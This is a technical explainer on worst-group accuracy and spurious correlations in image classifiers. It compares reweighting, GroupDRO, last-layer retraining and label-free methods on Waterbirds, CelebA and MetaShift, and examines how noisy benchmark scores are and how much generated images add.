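# How much generated images add to worst-group accuracy beyond reweighting and group-robust training

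## Worst-group accuracy and the datasets used to measure it

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. It uses whatever in those examples predicts the label, which may not be what people care about. Most photographs of gulls have water behind the bird and most photographs of woodpeckers have trees, so a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can get most images right from the background alone. It then misclassifies a gull in a wood. Researchers have tried to fix this by training differently on the images they already have, for instance by giving the rare ones more weight, or by using a generative model to make new images of the rare combinations. Finding out how much the generated images add requires a measure of the failure and some idea of how noisy that measure is.

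The class is what the classifier predicts, here waterbird or landbird. A spurious attribute is a feature, such as the background, that predicts the class in the training data but does not determine it. Each combination of class and spurious attribute is a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are rare in the training data because they break the usual link between bird and background.

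Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is on one image, and ERM looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss over all n training images as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every image counts the same, so a group with 1% of the images supplies 1% of the terms, and neglecting it costs little. Average accuracy hides the neglect in the same way. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 birds:

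| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 212 | 96% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier is right 95% of the time overall but no better than chance on waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would score 92% on this set.

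Worst-group accuracy is the obvious repair. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write it as

WGA(f) = min over groups g of Acc_g(f)

where Acc_g(f) is the share of group g's test images that classifier f gets right. In the table it is 50%. Papers usually print an average next to it, and that average is often not the plain share of correct test images. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, define it as the mean of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the training set. It estimates how the classifier would do on new data with the same skew as the old.

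Average and worst-group accuracy can differ greatly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on bird pictures with ERM and got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same setup gave 94.8% and 41.1% for hair colour in celebrity photographs. The networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in training, but this did not carry over to new images.

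*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mechanism with a toy problem. Each example has one feature that determines the class, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. A linear model trained with ERM separates the majority examples by the spurious feature, then uses the noise to memorise the few examples that this rule gets wrong. New minority examples have different noise, so the memorisation doesn't help the model classify them.

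### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to measure worst-group accuracy. They cut birds out of a collection of labelled photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. The largest group in the 4,795 training images is landbirds on land, with 3,498 images, and the smallest is waterbirds on land, with 56.

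Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each of land and water. Sagawa and colleagues did this to measure the rare groups with some precision, which was possible only because they were making the images themselves. They warn that a practitioner would normally draw the validation set from the skewed training data, where tuning for the worst group would be harder and noisier.

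CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Idrissi and colleagues count 24% blonds among the women and 2% among the men, while the people who are not blond divide almost evenly (71,629 women and 66,874 men). Unlike Waterbirds, which has two small groups, CelebA has one. It also has a class imbalance, since only 15% of all the training images show blond people. The test set is similarly skewed, with 180 blond men among its 19,962 images.

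Papers that use CelebA do not always train on the same data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues use a version with 24,267 blond and 24,267 non-blond people, which keeps all 1,387 blond men but discards most of the non-blond people. This removes the class imbalance before any method is applied.

On CelebA, a classifier can also have high worst-group accuracy and still be wrong about most of the men it labels blond. Suppose it gets 88% of the blond men right and 92% of the other men, and does better on women, so its worst-group accuracy is 88%. The test set has 7,535 men who are not blond, so the classifier labels about 603 of them blond, along with 158 men who are. Roughly four in five of the men it labels blond are not. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a similar pattern in practice. Worst-case precision (the share of images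 given a label that actually have it, for the label where that share is lowest) tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises. A gain in worst-group accuracy can therefore come from a shifted threshold as well as from better recognition.

MetaShift is the troublesome one. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, did not publish a single benchmark but a way of making them. They sorted annotated everyday photographs by what else is in the picture and got 12,868 sets of images over 410 classes: cats with sinks, dogs with surfboards, and so on. Anyone can combine these sets into a task, and people have. At least four cat-and-dog tasks go under the name:

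| Version | Training images | Test images | What ERM scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on shelves, Liang and Zou | 400 | 129, all dogs | 24.0% to 84.4% accuracy, depending on the training contexts |
| Indoor against outdoor, Liang and Zou | 1,700 | 576, balanced | 56.2% to 71.5% worst-group, depending on how rare the minority groups are |
| Cats and dogs on shelves | 1,024 or 1,123 | 460 | about 64% worst-group |
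| The version of Yang and colleagues | 2,276 | 874 | 82.1% worst-group |

Papers on generated images commonly use the third dataset. Its training images show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes. Its test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs on shelves. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses 1,024 training images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues use 1,123, with the same number of validation and test images.

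Scores cannot be meaningfully compared across these versions. Plain ERM gets a worst-group accuracy of 82% on the data of Yang and colleagues, which is higher than the 79.1% that Luo and colleagues report on the shelf version for their own method, which trains on generated images. The difference comes from the tasks rather than the methods, because the versions have different contexts, amounts of data and degrees of skew.

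No training image in the shelf version shows a shelf, so it has no minority group in the sense defined above, only two groups that are missing from training. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalisation and treat it as a separate problem from spurious correlation. Suites such as NICO++, which vary the context over many more classes, test it more broadly. Reweighting has no images of a cat on a shelf to upweight, whereas a generator can make them. Better results from generated images on this version are therefore weak evidence about cases where a few real minority images exist.

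MetaShift's labels are also unreliable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal image representations, excludes MetaShift because manual inspection of the cat and dog images found many with the wrong class or context, including pictures with no dog or no bike. A perfect classifier would score below 100% on a test set with wrong class labels, and in a group of about 200 images, each wrong label would lower its score by about half a percentage point.

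### How noisy is a worst-group score?

The test images of a group are a sample from all the images of that kind that one might have collected. If the classifier's true accuracy on that kind is p and the sample has n images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 180 blond men and an accuracy of 88%, that is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 180) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 83% to 93%. The same sum for all three benchmarks, again at 88%:

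| Benchmark | Smallest test group | One image is worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 (waterbirds, on either background) | 0.16 points | 1.3 points |
| CelebA | 180 (blond men) | 0.56 points | 2.4 points |
| MetaShift, shelf version | 201 (cats on shelves) | 0.50 points | 2.3 points |

The error grows as accuracy moves towards 50%. At 79% accuracy, which is closer to what good methods get on the shelf version, the error for the cats is 2.9 points.

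Most papers instead use the ± sign for the standard deviation across several training runs, usually three, with different random seeds. Idrissi and colleagues, who used five runs, say their figure covers variation in the order of the data, the random subsampling and the starting values of the last layer. All the runs use the same test images, so if the 180 blond men happen to be easy to classify, accuracy is inflated for every seed and the spread between seeds doesn't show it.

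Luo and colleagues report 85.7 ± 0.3 on CelebA over three runs. The ± 0.3 corresponds to about half of one photograph in the blond-men group, while the sampling error at that accuracy is 2.6 points. Three runs are also too few to estimate even the seed noise precisely. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported value.

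Sagawa and colleagues reported the sampling error. For GroupDRO, their method of shifting weight during training to the group with the highest loss, they give 91.4 (1.1) on Waterbirds and 88.9 (2.3) on CelebA, where the numbers in brackets match the sampling-error formula for 642 and 180 images. Yazdan Parast and colleagues include the same values in their comparison table, where the caption labels the ± figures as standard deviations over three seeds. They took the row from an earlier paper's table, so the mislabelling may predate their paper. A reader of their table would think GroupDRO unstable on CelebA and the newer methods, at ± 0.2 or ± 0.7, much steadier, because the table doesn't show that GroupDRO's ± measures sampling error while the others measure variation between seeds.

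Rival methods are tested on the same images, so the sampling error partly cancels when they are compared. How much cancels depends on how many images one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If two classifiers differ on 18 of the 180 blond men, each getting nine right that the other misses, the standard error of the difference is √18/180, or 2.4 points. If they differ on only four images, it is about 1.1 points. With two unrelated samples, it would be 3.4 points. Pairing can therefore reduce the error a lot, but calculating the reduction requires the predictions for each image, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

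Taking the minimum also biases the score downward. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 88% on both the cats and the dogs on shelves. In any one test set, one group will score lower than the other by chance, and the worst-group score is the lower of the two. Averaged over all possible test sets, it would be about 86.8%. The bias grows with more groups of similar accuracy. It disappears when one group is far below the rest, as with ERM on CelebA, because the minimum then always comes from that group. Methods that make accuracy similar across groups are still subject to the bias, so their measured gain over ERM is slightly too small.

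The validation sets have the same problem. Researchers commonly choose the training settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the shelf version of MetaShift has only 34 cat images in its validation set. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is 5.6 points, so the choice between two settings depends partly on chance.

ERM is the usual baseline, but its worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how it is tuned. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from a network with default settings. Idrissi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, but tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on the worst validation group. They got 85.5% without adding images or reweighting the existing ones. A method that uses generated images and reaches 89% would be 29 points better than the first baseline but 3.5 points better than the second.

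A fairer comparison measures how many points generated images add over the best method that has the same group labels, validation data and pretrained network but doesn't use generated images. On CelebA, a two-point gain would mean correctly classifying fewer than four more photographs of blond men.

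## Reweighting, GroupDRO and last-layer retraining

Several methods use group labels without generating images. Some give more weight to images from rare groups, others discard images from common groups, and last-layer retraining refits only the final layer of a trained network.

### Reweighting, resampling and subsampling

Besides its 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, the Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water. Group reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight that makes the groups count equally:

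minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ w(gᵢ) · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), with w(g) = n / (G · n_g)

Here gᵢ is the group of image i, G is the number of groups and n_g is the number of training images in group g. A waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4 and a landbird on land gets 0.34, so one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land.

Resampling produces the same balance by changing how often training draws each image. It picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then an image from that group. Each mini-batch, the set of images used for one update of the network, therefore contains equal numbers from every group on average. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that upweighting and upsampling are equivalent in expectation. Researchers use the terms loosely. Idrissi and colleagues,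 for example, call their method reweighting, although it changes the sampling probabilities and not the loss.

Subsampling discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. The method performs surprisingly well despite discarding so much data.

All three techniques can balance classes instead of groups, which requires no labels for the spurious attribute. JTT and SELF use no group labels for the training images and instead estimate which images to give extra weight.

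### GroupDRO

Reweighting fixes the weights before training starts. A group can still end up with a high loss, because its images are harder or because the network generalises badly from so few of them. GroupDRO adjusts the weights as it goes. Its objective is the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) is the average loss over the images of group g

Following only the worst group at each step would make training jump from one group to another. The algorithm instead keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

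1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group on the current mini-batch.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(η · L_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Update the network by gradient descent on the weighted loss Σ q_g · L_g.

The number η controls how fast the weights move. Idrissi and colleagues fix it at 0.1. With that value, equal starting weights and some invented losses, one update looks like this:

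| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.236 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.250 | 1.020 | 0.238 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.250 | 1.083 | 0.253 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 0.250 | 1.174 | 0.274 |

A single update barely changes the group weights, but the changes compound. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, waterbirds on land would end up with 76% of the weight. In real training, the loss on this group falls as its weight rises, and the weight then shifts to whichever group has the highest loss.

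Sagawa and colleagues also propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. This adds more to the loss of small groups, because a low training loss on 56 images is weaker evidence of a low test loss than the same loss on 3,498. In one of their Waterbirds networks, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 point on the largest.

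### Why the weights can stop mattering

A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the largest loss is too, and there is little left for any weighting to act on. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this when they trained GroupDRO with default settings. They then tried two ways to keep the network from fitting everything. The first was a strong L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's weights to the loss, and the second was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. Worst-group test accuracy was:

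| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

CelebA fits the explanation, since GroupDRO gains nothing there under default settings. Waterbirds fits less well, because GroupDRO is already 17 points ahead even though both networks classify every training image correctly.

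Under a strong penalty, lowering the loss on one group raises it on another, so the weights matter again. ERM fits the common groups better than the rare one. On Waterbirds, its training accuracy on the rare group is only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO.

The argument can be made more precise for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, logistic regression without regularisation converges towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training points on both sides. Only those points, the support vectors, determine its position. Idrissi and colleagues point out that multiplying a point's loss by any positive number does not change which points are nearest, so reweighting has no effect on the final boundary. Subsampling changes the boundary because it probably removes some of the support vectors.

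Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, worked out what goes wrong with the boundary. Their simplest case has one feature and two classes of unequal size. Suppose the feature has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with 3,498 images of the common class centred on −4 and 56 of the rare class centred on +4. The best boundary is 0. About one normal draw in 3,498 lies more than 3.4 above the mean, and about one in 56 lies more than 2.1 below it, so the common class reaches up to roughly −0.6 and the rare class only down to 1.9. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them, at 0.65, which is too close to the rare class. The classifier then gets 0.04% of new rare images wrong, about 13 times the 0.003% it would get wrong with the boundary at 0. Both errors are tiny because the theory applies only when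 the classes are far apart.

Giving the rare images 62 times the weight leaves the boundary at 0.65. Keeping only 56 of the common images moves the edge of the common class back to about −1.9 and the boundary to about 0. Adding 3,442 new images of the rare class would also move the boundary to about 0, by extending the edge of the rare class toward the common class. This is the best theoretical reason I can think of for generating images rather than copying them.

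 It depends on the generated images varying as much as new photographs would. Near-duplicates of the 56 originals would behave like copies.

The effect also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the feature is bounded, as in a uniform distribution, samples from both classes extend about equally far whatever the class sizes, and subsampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues find the same dependence when the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, except that the boundary tilts instead of shifting.

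In practice, training may stop long before this limit. Hill and colleagues trained the last layer for ten times the usual number of steps, and it still had not converged to the maximum-margin boundary. The weights therefore have an effect early in training, which is consistent with early stopping being helpful.

Early stopping also makes resampling behave like subsampling, as Idrissi and colleagues observe. Their best resampled network on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs of 4,795 draws each, with about 3,600 draws in total from each group. By then it had trained on each waterbird on land about 64 times, but had never trained on about 36% of the landbirds on land.

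### Last-layer retraining

An image network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer combines these into a prediction. ERM might fail on rare groups because the features don't describe the bird, or because the last layer puts too much weight on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by making their own versions of Waterbirds and testing each network twice, once on normal images and once with the background replaced by plain grey:

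| Training data | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds split evenly in each class | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background got 38.4% on normal images, but did about as well as the others once the background was removed, so it had learned to recognise the birds. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That may have helped, but the same paper reports similar results in small networks trained from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The method was limited there when an easy digit in the top half predicted the class perfectly. The features still carried enough information to tell coats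 from dresses in the bottom half, but not enough to tell cars from trucks with high accuracy.

DFR, short for Deep Feature Reweighting, builds on this:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer and compute the features φ(x) of a held-out set of images with group labels.
3. Subsample the held-out set so that every group is the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer on this balanced set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
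5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other random subsamples and average the fitted layers.

Step 4 solves

minimise over w, b: (1/m) Σ loss(w · φ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where m is the size of the balanced set. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of them to exactly zero, so features that mostly describe the background can drop out. Averaging over several subsamples makes use of more of the majority images and reduces the luck of any one draw.

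DFR also gets extra training data. On Waterbirds, it usually trains on held-out images from the validation set, which GroupDRO uses only for tuning. In that set, half of each class is on the unusual background. Half of the set contains about 66 waterbirds on land, more than the entire training set does.

Hill and colleagues tested whether last-layer retraining itself helps or whether the gains come only from a better-balanced held-out set. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the ERM stage and the last-layer stage, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out images to the training data of the plain ERM network. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when it was worse balanced. On the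 standard benchmarks, retraining on a held-out set with the same skew as the training set and no class balancing either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

Any study that retrains the last layer on generated images has to include a comparison with retraining on a balanced set of real images, because that would also improve worst-group accuracy.

### Upweighting or downsampling the last layer?

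DFR discards majority images, but it could also keep them all and upweight the rare ones. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved in 2024 that with unlimited data the two give the same classifier. The proof is short. If group g makes up a share π_g of the data, upweighting multiplies its loss by 1/(4π_g), and the expected loss becomes

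Σ π_g · (1/(4π_g)) · E_g[loss] = Σ (1/4) · E_g[loss]

which is the expected loss on data with four equal groups, exactly what downsampling produces. This holds for any loss and any distribution.

With limited data they can differ. The theory bounds the squared error in the fitted weights by a multiple of p/n for upweighting and p/n_min for downsampling, where p is the number of features and n_min is the size of the smallest group. In simulations, downsampling did worse with very few samples, but otherwise the methods converged at similar rates. On real images, with the last layer refitted on the validation set, the worst-group accuracies were:

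| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 85.5% | 43.3% |
| Upweighting | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Downsampling | 90.1 ± 0.8% | 80.7 ± 3.1% |

The 2.4-point difference on CelebA is smaller than the spread between downsampling runs and corresponds to about four of the 180 images of blond men in the test set.

*Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the comparison of upweighting and downsampling to data with label noise, because both techniques rely heavily on correct group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows, in theory and in experiments, that wrong labels for the spurious attribute hurt both. Correct labels seem to matter more than the choice between the two techniques.

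### What tuning does

Two large studies each tuned these methods under a common procedure. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, varying the learning rate, weight decay (an L2 penalty), batch size and any settings specific to the method. Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models for their benchmark, SpuCo. They sampled 16 combinations for each method and reran the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy, using three seeds. Both studies used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds and CelebA. These results are a few years old, but Hill and colleagues still used the same network in 2025.

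| Method | Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues | CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 80.1 ± 0.7 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Group resampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 88.1 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 88.6 ± 1.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | – | 85.6 ± 2.3 | – |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 85.7 ± 0.8 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 89.4 ± 0.1 |
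| DFR | – | 90.6 ± 0.4 | – | 89.1 ± 1.2 |

Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods that use group labels on either image dataset. Subsampling achieved the study's highest Waterbirds score using only 224 training images, which suggests that the task is easy for a pretrained network.

Joshi and colleagues found that simple group balancing beats GroupDRO on their harder datasets. On SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups, balancing gets 69.9%, against 65.5% for GroupDRO and 29.3% for ERM. They suspect that GroupDRO's shifting weights make optimisation harder with many groups, since minority groups of equal size ended up with very different weights. They also write that balancing wins on all their datasets, but their CelebA figures show GroupDRO slightly ahead.

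Balancing the classes instead of the groups is less dependable. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, class resampling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 79.7% to 82.9%, but class subsampling lowered it on Waterbirds from 85.5% to 82.4%. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports that the effects of class balancing are more nuanced than earlier work suggested.

Group labels raise worst-group accuracy more when they are used to choose settings on the validation set than when they are used in training. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, worst-group accuracy averaged over two image and two text datasets was 73.5% with ERM and 80.5% with GroupDRO, a difference of 7 points. When they chose settings by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points with ERM and 14.9 with GroupDRO. When they chose only among weakly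 regularised networks trained without early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points with GroupDRO and 12 with group resampling, but only 1.5 with group subsampling, as expected from the argument about support vectors.

Any of these methods can perform very badly with poor settings. Joshi and colleagues report that the worst combination of settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, a dataset with more than one spurious feature, their tuning improved on an earlier paper's scores for the same methods by 23% on average and by up to 37%.

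### How far the same baseline varies

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% with default settings and 85.5% with tuned ones. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% on their own reconstruction of the dataset, and Joshi and colleagues got 80.1%. Some of this spread is due to luck in the hyperparameter search. The five best ERM settings that Idrissi and colleagues found ranged from 79.4% to 85.6% on the test set, a range that includes the 80.1% from Joshi and colleagues.

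GroupDRO's scores vary too, from 85.7% in the SpuCo benchmark to 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' paper. A new method that scores 89% would beat GroupDRO by about three points or trail it by about two, depending on which figure is used. For last-layer retraining with downsampling and an L1 penalty, the Waterbirds scores are close (90.6% and 90.1%), but on CelebA Joshi and colleagues report 89.1% and Welfert and colleagues report 80.7%.

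A weak baseline inflates a claimed gain because the gain then includes the effect of every other difference between the methods, including tuning. Even tuned ERM can be too weak a baseline. A method that uses generated images and scores 90.0% on Waterbirds would beat the tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues by 4.5 points, but group subsampling alone would account for 3.6 of them. The remaining 0.9 points are less than the standard error of the test set. The method would score 0.6 points below DFR in the SpuCo benchmark.

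Waterbirds may not have room for a much larger gain. A generator that only put the existing birds on new backgrounds could at best produce something like the evenly split training set of Kirichenko and colleagues, on which ERM got 91.9%, 1.3 points above the DFR score in SpuCo. To go well beyond 91.9%, a generator would probably have to add birds that differ from those in the training set.

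## What each method is told about the groups

DFR and GroupDRO work only if someone has labelled the background behind each bird or the gender of each celebrity. A method that generates images may need less of this labelling or just as much, and its score means little until one knows which. Group labels can enter in four places:

- Training. GroupDRO and group resampling need the group of every training image, which means 4,795 labels on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA.
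- Choosing settings. Anyone who picks settings by worst-group validation accuracy needs labels for the validation images, 1,199 on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA.
- Fitting. DFR trains its last layer on validation images and uses their group labels to balance them.
- Steering a generator. A researcher who writes the prompt "a waterbird in a forest" already knows which group is rare.

| Method | Group information used for | Pretrained models besides the classifier |
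|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO, group resampling | training, choosing settings | none |
| DFR | fitting the last layer, choosing settings | none |
| Tuned ERM, JTT, LfF, SELF | choosing settings | none |
| SSA, PG-DRO | fitting a predictor of the spurious attribute, choosing settings | none |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | nothing | none |
| ASPIRE, then ERM | nothing | language model, image editor, image generator |
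| ASPIRE, then DFR | fitting the last layer, choosing settings | language model, image editor, image generator |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | steering the generator or choosing settings | image generator, segmentation model |
| FFR | balancing the generated images | image generator |
| Clustered DreamBooth | steering the generator | image generator |
| SAGE | nothing directly | CLIP, Stable Diffusion |

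From ASPIRE down, the table lists methods that generate images, as described by Luo and colleagues. Their comparison uses the same tick for labels that steer a generator and labels used for model selection, so the entry for Diffusion Driven Balancing says "or".

### Finding minority images through a network's errors

Training labels are the most expensive kind because the training set is the largest. JTT, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaces them with a guess:

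1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
3. Train a second network with ERM on a dataset that contains each image in E λ times and every other image once.

The second network therefore minimises

λ · Σ over E of loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ over the rest of loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

An early-stopped network relies heavily on the background, so it misclassifies a much larger share of the birds on unusual backgrounds than of the rest. On Waterbirds, its error set includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these make up only 19% of the set. The group figures of Liu and colleagues imply that over half of the set shows waterbirds on water, a majority group.

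The error set includes these images because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowers worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of JTT's gain seems to come from balancing the classes. Which particular images are in the set hardly matters, since swapping each one for another from the same group lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) describes JTT's second stage as GroupDRO on the inferred groups, but the published JTT algorithm uses plain ERM on the enlarged dataset.

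LfF, short for Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first has the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of the usual cross-entropy loss, so images that the network already classifies confidently count for more, and it comes to depend even more on the shortcut. The second network weights each image by

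w = loss₁ / (loss₁ + loss₂)

where loss₁ and loss₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses. Suppose the first network gives a landbird on land a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.7. The weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.36) = 0.13. For a waterbird on land with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, it is 2.30 / (2.30 + 0.92) = 0.72.

### What validation labels are worth

JTT and LfF use no group labels in training, but their published scores rely on settings chosen using those labels. Liu and colleagues compared settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy with settings chosen by average validation accuracy. The comparison included CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction of training images with the highest current loss.

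| Method | Waterbirds, by worst group | Waterbirds, by average | CelebA, by worst group | CelebA, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When settings are chosen by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, JTT loses 40.5 points on CelebA and LfF loses 52.8, with the same training methods. Both end up below the 47.2% that plain ERM got in the same experiments when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that choosing by average accuracy tends to pick networks with weaker regularisation and more epochs, and giving some examples extra weight stops having an effect under those conditions.

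Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell when the validation set had no group labels. It fell by about 15 points for ERM and GroupDRO and by 19.7 for JTT. Group subsampling had the smallest drop, at 10.4 points.

It is possible to do better than 40.6% without labels. A researcher who knows that some groups are rare could use fixed settings, or choose settings by accuracy on the worst class instead of average accuracy. The labels therefore probably add less than 40.5 points.

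Validation group labels also distort comparisons. Among the methods without group labels, Luo and colleagues list JTT at 40.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA and their own method, SAGE, at 85.7%. SAGE's lead is 45 points in that comparison but 4.6 points when JTT uses validation labels. Their JTT row also lists an average accuracy of 88.0%, which Liu and colleagues report for the network chosen by worst-group accuracy, so the row seems to combine results from two different networks.

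JTT's advantage over ERM is uncertain. With equal tuning, JTT matched the ERM of Idrissi and colleagues on Waterbirds, at 85.6%, but scored about four points lower on CelebA, at 75.6 ± 7.7%.

### How few labels last-layer retraining needs

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, measured how many minority images retraining the last layer requires. On CelebA, they began with 92 held-out images from each group, then replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total constant. On Waterbirds, they replaced images from both minority groups in the same way.

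| Minority images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% |

Before last-layer retraining, the ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 72.4% on Waterbirds and 44.1% on CelebA. On CelebA, retraining with 23 blond men achieves about three quarters of the full gain. With about two, it still gains 17 points, nearly all of which must come from balancing the classes. Waterbirds needs a larger share of its minority images, partly because its held-out set is so small that 25% is only about eight images from each minority group.

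LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether the held-out images need group labels at all. In each retraining row below, the held-out data come from half of the validation set:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no retraining | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| Last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| Last layer, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% |

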